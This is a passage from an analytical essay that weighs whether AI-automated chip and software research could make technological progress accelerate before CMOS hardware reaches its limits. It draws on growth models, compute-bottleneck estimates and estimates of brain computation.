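Under premise 4, hardware will reach its limits before feedback can accelerate progress. Feedback could work through hardware in two ways. AI systems could design better chips, which would run more AI designers. Or AI-controlled robots could build more chip factories, which would raise total computation even if chips did not improve.

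### The condition for acceleration

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and Ord applies it to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the technology. For chips, it can stand for the computation that a chip of a given price performs.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of that labour. It affects how fast everything happens, but not whether growth accelerates.
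- λ, which is at most 1, describes what extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or are hard to coordinate.
- β, which is above 0, describes how much harder research gets as the technology advances. If β is 0.2, each doubling of A lowers the percentage growth rate by 13 percent unless L rises.

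With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down. But if AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour depends on the technology itself, so L = C × A. In models of software, C is the stock of computation and A is the efficiency of the programs. For chips, C can be the number of chips that do research, and A the computation each one performs. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

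If C stays constant, growth accelerates when the exponent is above 1. This happens when λ is larger than β, or when r = λ/β is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, which has the same threshold.)

The ratio r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the technology can then double λ/β times before the extra difficulty cancels the gain, so r = λ/β. When research is fully automated, those r doublings also double the AI workforce r times. If r is above 1, the workforce grows by more than the one doubling needed to keep the growth rate steady.

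### What the chip data imply

Bloom and his co-authors found that chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5. Their other ways of counting researchers give values between about 4.6 and 7, all far above the threshold. Chips are an exception, since their figures for the whole economy imply an r of about a third.

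These data don't show how fast the acceleration would be, because a steady trend gives only the ratio of λ to β. The table assumes an r of 5, full automation, a constant number of research chips and an initial doubling time of two years.

| λ | β | Thousandfold after | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 12 years | 18 years |

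At the old rate, a thousandfold improvement would take twenty years.

An r of 5 may not refute premise 4 for chips, because it measures the return on all research spending, including equipment, test chips and materials, and AI labour can replace only part of that. If doubling the thinking alone raises total research effort by a factor of 2^a, the value of r for the feedback loop is 5a. With an a of 0.5, r is 2.5 and progress still accelerates, but with an a of 0.1, r is 0.5 and progress slows down. The break-even point is an a of 0.2, which automated research seems able to exceed. But the formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments, and in practice an engineer may have to wait for a test result.

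The value of r also depends on the period and the measure of progress. Bloom's data end in 2014, and TSMC's planned processes would raise transistor density by only about 40 percent between 2023 and 2028, or just under 7 percent a year. If research effort were still growing at 7 percent a year, r would now be about 1 for density and almost 4 for computation per dollar, which has been rising by about 30 percent a year. So an r measured during the best decades of Moore's law may be a poor guide to research near the end of it.

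### How many researchers can work at once

The equation also assumes that λ stays the same regardless of the number of researchers. This can't be tested for a sudden expansion with historical data, because chip research effort took 43 years to rise 18-fold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading AI developer's present computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

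The economist Phil Trammell doubts that extra researchers would keep speeding up progress by a constant proportion. His paper *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would let them test many ideas at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

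Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the usual model, the tools that let researchers divide up work and combine the results. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the ability to use them. If the tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology being researched, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve more slowly than that technology, automation may only raise the growth rate once.

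Automated researchers could be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share all their code and records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. He notes that hardly anyone has studied how large it would be, and suggests testing it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed time to solve it. The results would apply more to software than to chips, because a batch of test wafers takes months regardless of the number of researchers.

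### Why the generation time has to shrink

In the equations so far, each tiny improvement speeds up research immediately, but real feedback takes time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, for example, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume builds up in steps. Ord calls the duration of each step the generation time, and shows that it largely determines whether growth can be singular.

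He writes T_n for the time that the nth trip round the loop takes, and A_n for the level of the technology afterwards. Growth is singular only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, so infinitely many trips fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- A_n eventually passes every finite level. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. In one loop that meets both, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. In one that fails, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The second loop improves the technology far more on every trip, but its trip times shrink slightly too slowly, so their sum has no limit.

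The example that fails grows much faster in practice. If A starts at 1, it reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 on the first three trips, and a 620-digit number on the fourth, after 25 months. In the example that passes, A becomes infinite after about 100 years but is only about 70 after 50 years. Ord's theorem therefore doesn't show that growth without a singularity would be slow.

The more important result for hardware is that growth becomes exponential if generation times stop shrinking and each generation still improves the technology by the same percentage. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. In an acceleration, he expects growth to start at the human pace, speed up as generation times fall, settle into a faster exponential, and then level off near some ceiling.

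The speed of that faster exponential depends on the minimum. Doubling performance every three months, as in the earlier fabrication example, would be very fast. But if each doubling takes three years, performance rises by only 26 percent a year, less than the 41 percent a year of Moore's law.

### How long chips, factories and lithography take

The loops through hardware differ enormously in length:

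| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and installing a simple AI chip | Google's first TPU, made on an older process | 15 months |
| Designing a leading processor | Typical project | 2 to 3 years |
| Manufacturing a batch of advanced chips | Typical production run | about 3 months |
| Building a factory for older processes | TSMC in Kumamoto, Japan, 2022 to 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
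| Building a factory for advanced chips | TSMC's first in Arizona, 2021 to 2024 | about 3½ years |
| Developing a new lithography method | Extreme ultraviolet, mid-1980s to about 2019 | over 30 years |

Faster thinking would speed up chip design more than the other stages. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and another six to manufacture, test and install. If AI made the design instantaneous, the generation time would fall from 30 months to six, a fivefold speed-up. Any further gain would have to come from faster manufacturing, testing or installation.

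Better chip designs can't supply unlimited gains on an existing manufacturing process. Between 2016 and 2024, better use of each transistor gave Nvidia's AI chips just under three doublings in 16-bit speed. If AI delivered the next three doublings in a year or two, further progress would increasingly depend on new manufacturing processes, which take longer to develop. Ord argues similarly that the fastest improvement loops in AI software cover only a small part of what makes a system better, so their gains would soon run out if nothing else improved.

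Some of the longer times could fall considerably. Exyte, a company that builds chip factories, estimates that building one takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. The physical constraints are the same in both places, so much of the extra time must come from permits, working practices and a shortage of experienced builders. AI could help reduce some of these delays, and governments could remove some of them without AI.

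The development of extreme ultraviolet lithography would have been harder to speed up. Engineers needed a much brighter light source, nearly perfect mirrors and new light-sensitive materials, and they had to build and test one version after another. Better simulations might have made many of those versions unnecessary. But even if AI made the work ten times as fast, a successor that required as much work would still take more than three years to develop, and factories that use it would then have to be built.

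Chip companies offset some of these delays by overlapping projects. If each chip takes three years, a company can still release one every year by having three teams work on different chips at once. This shortens the time between products, but not the time before a better chip can help design its successor. Chan and his co-authors concentrate on software partly because developers can put an improved AI system back to work almost immediately, while hardware improvements usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

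### What AI has achieved in chip design

AI is already speeding up parts of chip design, but most of the measurements come from companies reporting on their own tools.

In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large blocks on a chip in under six hours, and that its layouts were at least as good as those that took engineers months. Google has since used the system on several generations of its AI chips. For Trillium, announced in 2024, Google reported that AlphaChip's layouts had wires about 6 percent shorter than its engineers' layouts.

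Nvidia said in 2022 that AI-designed adders could be 25 percent smaller than equally fast ones from a commercial tool, and that its H100 contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. It also reported that a program running on a couple of GPUs for a few days could do most of the work of adapting a library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process, a job that had previously taken about ten people most of a year.

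AI systems that write code have since taken on other parts of chip design. In 2025, Google said its AlphaEvolve system had found unnecessary bits in a multiplication circuit, and that it would use the simplified circuit in an upcoming chip. In 2026, the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The processor's 1.48 GHz speed came from a simulation using an academic model of a 7 nm process, not from a manufactured chip.

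Independent tests have been less favourable. In 2023, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce AlphaChip's results by using Google's published code and reconstructing the missing parts. Commercial software usually did better, as did simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones. Igor Markov, who has also studied the physical limits of computing, reached a similar conclusion.

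Google replied that Kahng's group had not trained the system on other chips first and had given it much less computing power. It also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. These objections are reasonable because the test did not measure AlphaChip as Google uses it. But Google's best evidence comes from its own unpublished designs, so outsiders can't check it.

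General-purpose models also had trouble with chip design in 2025. Nvidia compiled 783 problems in hardware design and testing, and the best model solved only about a third of the code-writing problems on its first attempt. Models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence of how well models from late 2026 would do.

None of the reported gains doubles a whole chip's performance. The time savings are larger, but each applies to only one stage. If arranging the blocks takes three months of a 24-month project, doing it in six hours shortens the project by about an eighth. Avoiding mistakes could save more time. In a 2024 industry survey for Siemens, only 14 percent of chip projects got a working design on the first attempt. The others needed corrections, which can mean waiting months for another batch. AI that found more errors in simulation would reduce the number of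 these waits, even though thinking alone seems unable to speed up manufacturing itself.

### Robots that build factories

A plateau in chip quality would not stop the second hardware loop. If robots could build factories that made more robots and chips, total computation could grow as long as energy and materials were sufficient. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economics of full automation and concluded that self-replicating machines would by themselves sharply raise economic growth. They found that automated research would speed growth further but might not be enough on its own.

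US manufacturing gives a rough idea of how fast automated factories could copy themselves at first. In 2022 it produced about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If it could devote all its production to copying itself, it would double in about two years. AI could organise the work better, but robots would also have to expand the mines, power stations and transport that factories depend on.

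A constant doubling time gives only exponential growth, but the doubling time shortens if robots get cheaper as their number rises. If the doubling time starts at two years, and both it and the cost of a robot halve after every three doublings, the first three doublings take six years, the next three take three years and the three after that take eighteen months. The number of robots then rises 512-fold in ten and a half years, instead of eighteen. If this pattern continued, the number would become infinite after twelve years, but the pattern would fail Ord's Zeno condition as soon as the time to build a factory stopped falling.

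Chip factories would be among the hardest things for robots to copy. Their lithography machines come from one company, which relies on thousands of suppliers, and some parts must be extraordinarily precise. Robots could not double the output of advanced chips without reproducing most of this supply chain. Robots would probably start building chip factories later than AI starts automating chip design, because construction requires machines that can do skilled physical work as well as AI that can plan it.

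### Linked research and the slowest tasks

So far, this section has considered whether each feedback loop could accelerate on its own. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better software makes AI chip designers more efficient, and better chips run more AI software researchers. Higher output also funds more research. In the model, growth becomes super-exponential when these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

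A simplified case with two fields shows why the links matter. Let r be 0.8 for software and 5 for chips. Suppose AI does all software research, while doubling the AI workforce raises the total effort in chip research by a factor of only 2^0.05, or about 3.5 percent. Software alone is below the threshold of 1, and so is chip research, at 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. But both fields add to the same AI workforce, so their returns add up:

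0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05

The combined loop is just above the threshold, so a small amount of automation in a field with high returns can be enough to cause acceleration, even though neither field would accelerate by itself.

Davidson and his colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other fields 5 percent automated, it reached a singularity within six years. The result depends on the model and its assumptions, including that AI first automates an entire field of research.

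The main objection is that the slowest tasks in research can hold up the rest. As with Amdahl's law for parallel chips, if people still do a fifth of a project at the old speed, the whole project can go at most five times as fast, however good the AI is. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have made a version of this argument. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call it "endogenous dampening" in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, and accept that their 13 percent automation threshold there assumes no bottlenecks.

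They answer that AI can keep taking over the remaining tasks. If the share left to people halved every year, from a fifth to a tenth to a twentieth, the maximum speed-up would rise from five times to ten to twenty. In their model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Chan and his co-authors treat this as indirect evidence, because nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow research. Davidson and Korinek are among those co-authors, so this assessment is not independent.

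Automation would help with some slow tasks in chip development more than others. AI could plausibly take over design checking from human engineers. A batch of wafers also spends three months in a factory, which AI can't eliminate but might help engineers shorten. If each major advance in manufacturing also requires a new factory that takes three years to build, only two such advances fit into the simulation's six years. Most of the acceleration in that time would have to come from software and from better chip designs that existing factories can make.

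## Acceleration from better software on fixed hardware

If AI systems could speed up progress by improving only their own software, premise 1 would be false, because the feedback would not depend on better chips. Suppose a company's computers never improve, but the AI systems that do its research find a way to run themselves with half as many operations. The company can then run twice as many of them on the same machines, and the larger group looks for ways to reduce the operations further.

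Better software can reduce the computation needed to run a finished model (inference) or to produce one (training). More efficient inference lets the same chips run more copies of a model, and more efficient training lets them produce a more capable one. Chan and colleagues treat doubling either efficiency as equivalent to doubling the research workforce. They call this assumption "potentially questionable" for training, since nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

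Chan and colleagues base their figure of millions of AI researchers on an estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, give or take about a factor of ten. OpenAI could run that many only if it used none of this capacity to serve customers.

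### Estimates of the return to software research

As with chips, fully automated software research accelerates if r is above 1, that is, if doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They measured research output using earlier estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given result had fallen, and measured effort by counting the papers published in each field. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

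The estimates are very uncertain. The 90 percent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, while the intervals for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38. These intervals also depend on the assumption that the number of papers is a good measure of research effort. Language models use many ideas from other fields, such as a type of connection between layers that computer-vision researchers developed, and a count of language papers leaves that work out. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that progress was steady, because they had only one average rate of progress for each field.

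Another method uses spending and staff numbers at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, research computing grew about 3.7-fold, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency roughly threefold. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, r is 0.96, just below the threshold. This method leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also uses. Academic staff and computing probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

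### How soon progress could be ten times as fast

Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to calculate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. They averaged the values for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumed that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before:

| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time |
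|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months |
| 9th | 2 weeks | 17 months |

After nine doublings, progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start, so what used to take a year takes about five weeks. Chan and colleagues say this would happen if r stayed constant and nothing else slowed research.

The λ of 1.40 is implausible, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, reaching a tenfold pace takes 23 months instead of 17.

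The initial pace of software progress is also uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to the tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The lowest they list for the largest training runs is 2.5-fold. With Chan and colleagues' other figures unchanged, a tenfold acceleration would take 35 months if software initially improves 2.5-fold a year and 14 months if it improves tenfold.

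The value of r matters more. If r is 1.1 and λ is 1, the same acceleration takes five and a half years and about 36 doublings of software efficiency, which may be far more doublings than are still possible.

Training time could also slow the loop. A large training run can take three months or more, but the ninth doubling in the table takes two weeks. Companies could shorten their runs as training became more efficient, or keep improving a model they had already trained. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach could go.

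### Whether experiments need more hardware

The main hardware-based objection is that AI systems doing research need computing for experiments as well as for thinking. To test a new training method, they usually have to train models with it. On fixed hardware, the number of researchers could grow a thousandfold while the computing available for tests stayed the same. If good ideas depend on those tests, the extra researchers would mostly be waiting to run experiments, and explosive progress in software would still require growing hardware.

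The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing, a company uses σ percent more computing per worker. Enough extra thinking can make up for missing experiments when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1, research effort has a maximum, however many researchers there are. The table uses the standard formula, with equal weights for computing and labour.

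| σ | Most that unlimited researchers can multiply research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | no increase |

The second row corresponds to an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which gives a maximum speed-up of about 30 times. If computing had a weight of two-thirds, that row's maximum would fall to 7.6 times.

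A maximum of this kind rules out infinite growth unless research gets easier as software improves. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion. A maximum still allows a singularity-like acceleration. At 30 times the normal pace, a year's progress would take 12 days, although diminishing returns would eventually slow the pace.

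If σ is exactly 1, there is no maximum, but extra researchers help less because only one of the two inputs grows. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so r must be multiplied by the remaining third. This lowers their estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. On this assumption, software research on fixed hardware would slow down even if AI did all of it.

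Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using 27 yearly observations, they compared each company's research computing per employee with the price of labour relative to computing. One of their two analyses treats the amount of computing as the input to research. The other uses the number of experiments instead, and assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the company's largest training runs.

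A simplified example shows how the same purchases can give different values of σ, depending on whether research is measured in computing or in experiments. Suppose wages stay constant while computing becomes ten times cheaper, and a company responds by using 100 times as much research computing per employee. Measured in computing, σ is 2, because the company has moved strongly towards the cheaper input. But suppose its largest training runs also grew 100-fold, and a useful experiment has to be as large as one of those runs. Each experiment now costs ten times as much as before, yet the company still runs the same number per employee. It has not replaced experiments with labour despite the higher price, so measured in experiments, σ is 0.

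The real data gave a σ of 2.58 when computing was the input, which means labour can easily replace computing. With large experiments as the input, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

Neither result is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. An error in this ratio would not change σ if the true ratio was constant, but a changing ratio could distort both results, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be "badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90 percent of research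 and development computing went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

The higher value of σ also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices. Another calculation lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still allow unlimited researchers to multiply research effort more than 300-fold.

Better software might also relieve the shortage of experiments by reducing the computation each one needs. If doubling efficiency let a company run twice as many useful experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers, the threshold for acceleration would again be an r of 1. But the number of experiments wouldn't grow this way if every useful one needed as many operations as the company's largest training run, because fixed hardware can perform only a limited number of runs that size.

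The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, one such gain doesn't remove the bottleneck, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

The most useful missing data would be how much computing each company uses each year for experiments and for its largest training runs. Ho and Whitfill also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it would be cheaper to run this experiment with AI agents, or to ask research managers how much they would gain from twice the staff, twice the computing or both. Testing whether small experiments predict results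 at the largest scale would still require paying for a full-sized training run.

### Algorithms that help only at large scale

Fixed hardware might also limit what better algorithms can achieve, because some of the most important ones save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations multiplied this gain by less than ten, so the total at small scale was under 100-fold.

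Most of the difference came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The largest was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching modest accuracy and 29 times as efficient at reaching higher accuracy, which takes more computation. They estimate that it was about 77 times as efficient at the scale of 2017 training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a slightly higher figure for 2017, but only about sixfold for training runs of 10^15 FLOP.

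According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the paper, 91 percent of the gains in training runs of 2 × 10^23 FLOP came from two changes: the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. Together, the other innovations tested gave less than a tenfold gain.

This is a problem for the estimates of r, because they come from a period when training runs were growing quickly. Some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill attribute to research may have required larger training runs. If so, r would be lower on fixed hardware than in the historical data, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

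Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. If T is 100 and A is 10, capability is 1,000. Raising A to 100 increases capability to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect until T grows.

They also give a reason to doubt that this will always be true of software. Companies whose computers were growing had good reason to look for algorithms that worked well on larger ones. If hardware stopped improving, the companies would look for ways to get more out of training runs of the same size, as university laboratories with small budgets already do. We can't tell from the historical data how much they would find.

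Software progress that depends on larger training runs would slow only gradually after chips stopped improving, as long as companies kept buying more of them.

### What AI has done for the pace of research so far

AI companies report that their systems already do much of the work of developing new ones. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic and OpenAI, collect several of the companies' own figures. AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

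These figures measure how much work AI does, not how fast research advances. A company can produce several times as much code and still wait as long for its experiments. The productivity figures are also mostly self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. AI systems also still fail at some research tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6, its latest model, can't solve some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can.

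Cunningham and colleagues used the survey of Anthropic's staff to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that acceleration would continue without additional human researchers or training computation. Their condition therefore also applies after a hardware plateau. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score.

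They estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They also assume that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, because both roughly tripled each year in the data they use. To keep the loop going, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15 percent per point.

The actual increase appears to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI has since made engineers four times as productive, their productivity has risen by about 9 percent per point. Even that is probably too high, because labour is only one input to research, and Cunningham and colleagues think the survey overstates the benefit.

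The 15 percent threshold is also very uncertain. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate on their list, and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. A twofold productivity gain, the top of METR's range, would amount to only about 4.4 percent per point, below both thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. The newest models could have a much larger effect than an average since early 2025 shows.

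They also cite a METR test, led by Cunningham, that doesn't rely on surveys. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to human labour diminished much more slowly. On this task, running the same agents for longer would not have replaced human researchers, so a software explosion would require agents that also find better ideas.

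## Whether the plateau comes before the acceleration

Under premise 4, hardware plateaus before an acceleration. Whether this happens depends on how much hardware can still improve when the feedback starts. If only one more doubling is possible at that point, feedback through hardware hardly matters.

### What fits into a 200-fold gain

The estimate for CMOS chips left room for roughly a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency, which is about 7.6 doublings. At two years per doubling, that gain would take about 15 years.

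Now suppose that AI systems do all the chip research and every doubling of efficiency doubles the speed of that research. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so chips reach the ceiling in just under four years. If no doubling can take less than a year, the first takes two years and the other 6.6 take one year each, or 8.6 years in total. The table also includes three cases between these extremes.

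| Time per doubling | Years to a 200-fold gain | Gain in the final year |
|---|---|---|
| Always two years | 15.3 | 1.4-fold |
| Halves every time | just under 4 | 50-fold |
| Halves until it reaches three months | 4.7 | 16-fold |
| Halves until it reaches one year | 8.6 | 2-fold |
| Falls by 29 percent every time | 6.3 | 9-fold |
| One year of thinking, which halves every time, plus one year of manufacturing and testing, which doesn't | 9.6 | 2-fold |

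The same ceiling allows either a singularity-like acceleration or a much milder one, depending on how short the doubling time can get. If it keeps halving without limit, chips improve fourfold in the first three years and 50-fold in the fourth, then stop at the ceiling. A 50-fold gain would take 11 years at the old rate. If a doubling always takes at least a year, progress is never more than twice as fast as before.

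The example assumes that research speeds up as much as efficiency improves, which overstates the speedup. More efficient chips let a data centre run more AI researchers on the same electricity. If twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, as in the fifth row. If AI shortens only the thinking part of research, as in the last row, the acceleration mostly disappears. All the rows assume research doesn't get harder. If it does, every case with feedback takes longer.

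A late start has a similar effect. The 200-fold estimate starts from Nvidia's H100 of 2022. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, the slower of the historical trends, chips will have 4.7 doublings left in 2030 and one left in 2040. Feedback that starts in 2030 could still improve efficiency 26-fold. If it starts in 2040, it could only double efficiency, however fast it works, and Premise 4 would be nearly right about CMOS chips.

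### How much computation a researcher needs

Forecasters have long used the human brain as a benchmark to estimate when feedback could start. They reason that, with the right software, a computer that performs as many operations as a researcher's brain could do the same work.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that the brain performs about 10^17 operations per second by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He thought the true figure could be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and carry the same information. Moravec had estimated only 10^14 for the whole brain by comparing the retina with computer programs that find edges in images. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

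The hardware arrived roughly on schedule. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than even the higher estimate. But there was still no human-level AI, so computing speed alone was not enough to produce it.

Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough estimate of the brain's computation. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One method estimates the computation needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to do the brain's tasks, and he finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is necessary. A program might need less computation than these figures if it does a task more efficiently than a brain does. Carlsmith also warns that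 the right software may be very hard to create, and that a computer needs enough memory and bandwidth as well as speed.

Neuroscience has not settled the question since. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses Carlsmith's 10^15, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) calculates between 8.6 × 10^16 and about 6 × 10^18, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

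Estimates for brain emulation, which means copying a brain's biological workings in a computer, can be much higher. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the copy needs. An AI that designs chips or writes software doesn't have to copy a brain this way, so the upper end is little help in estimating when feedback could start.

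### What developers can already run

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models. At the small share of peak speed that such chips usually reach, they could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, or an average of 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

The table shows how many researchers this could support with Carlsmith's central figure, and with figures 1,000 times lower and higher.

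| FLOP/s per researcher | Researchers on OpenAI's hardware of late 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10^12 | 116 million |
| 10^15 | 116,000 |
| 10^18 | 116 |

At 10^15 FLOP/s per researcher, hardware is already sufficient. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together employ roughly 10,000 people, not all of them researchers.

At 10^18, OpenAI would need 86 times as much computation to run 10,000 AI researchers. If this had to come entirely from more efficient CMOS chips, it would use up 6.4 of the 7.6 available doublings before the feedback became strong. The hardware could then improve only another 2.3-fold, so premise 4 holds in this kind of case.

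But a developer can also buy more chips. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an 86-fold increase would take just over three years from late 2025. Limits on spending and power make such growth hard to sustain, but even at 2.5-fold a year, the increase would take about five years. If the budget stayed fixed and computation per dollar rose by 30 percent a year, it would take 17 years.

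Better software would shorten the wait further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the efficiency of running a model of given ability improves about tenfold a year, while the computation available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could increase the number of AI researchers 25-fold a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold error in the brain estimate would delay the start of the feedback by just over two years. But if the brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s and software could not reduce that, OpenAI's shortfall would be 86,000-fold, and CMOS chips would almost certainly plateau before closing it.

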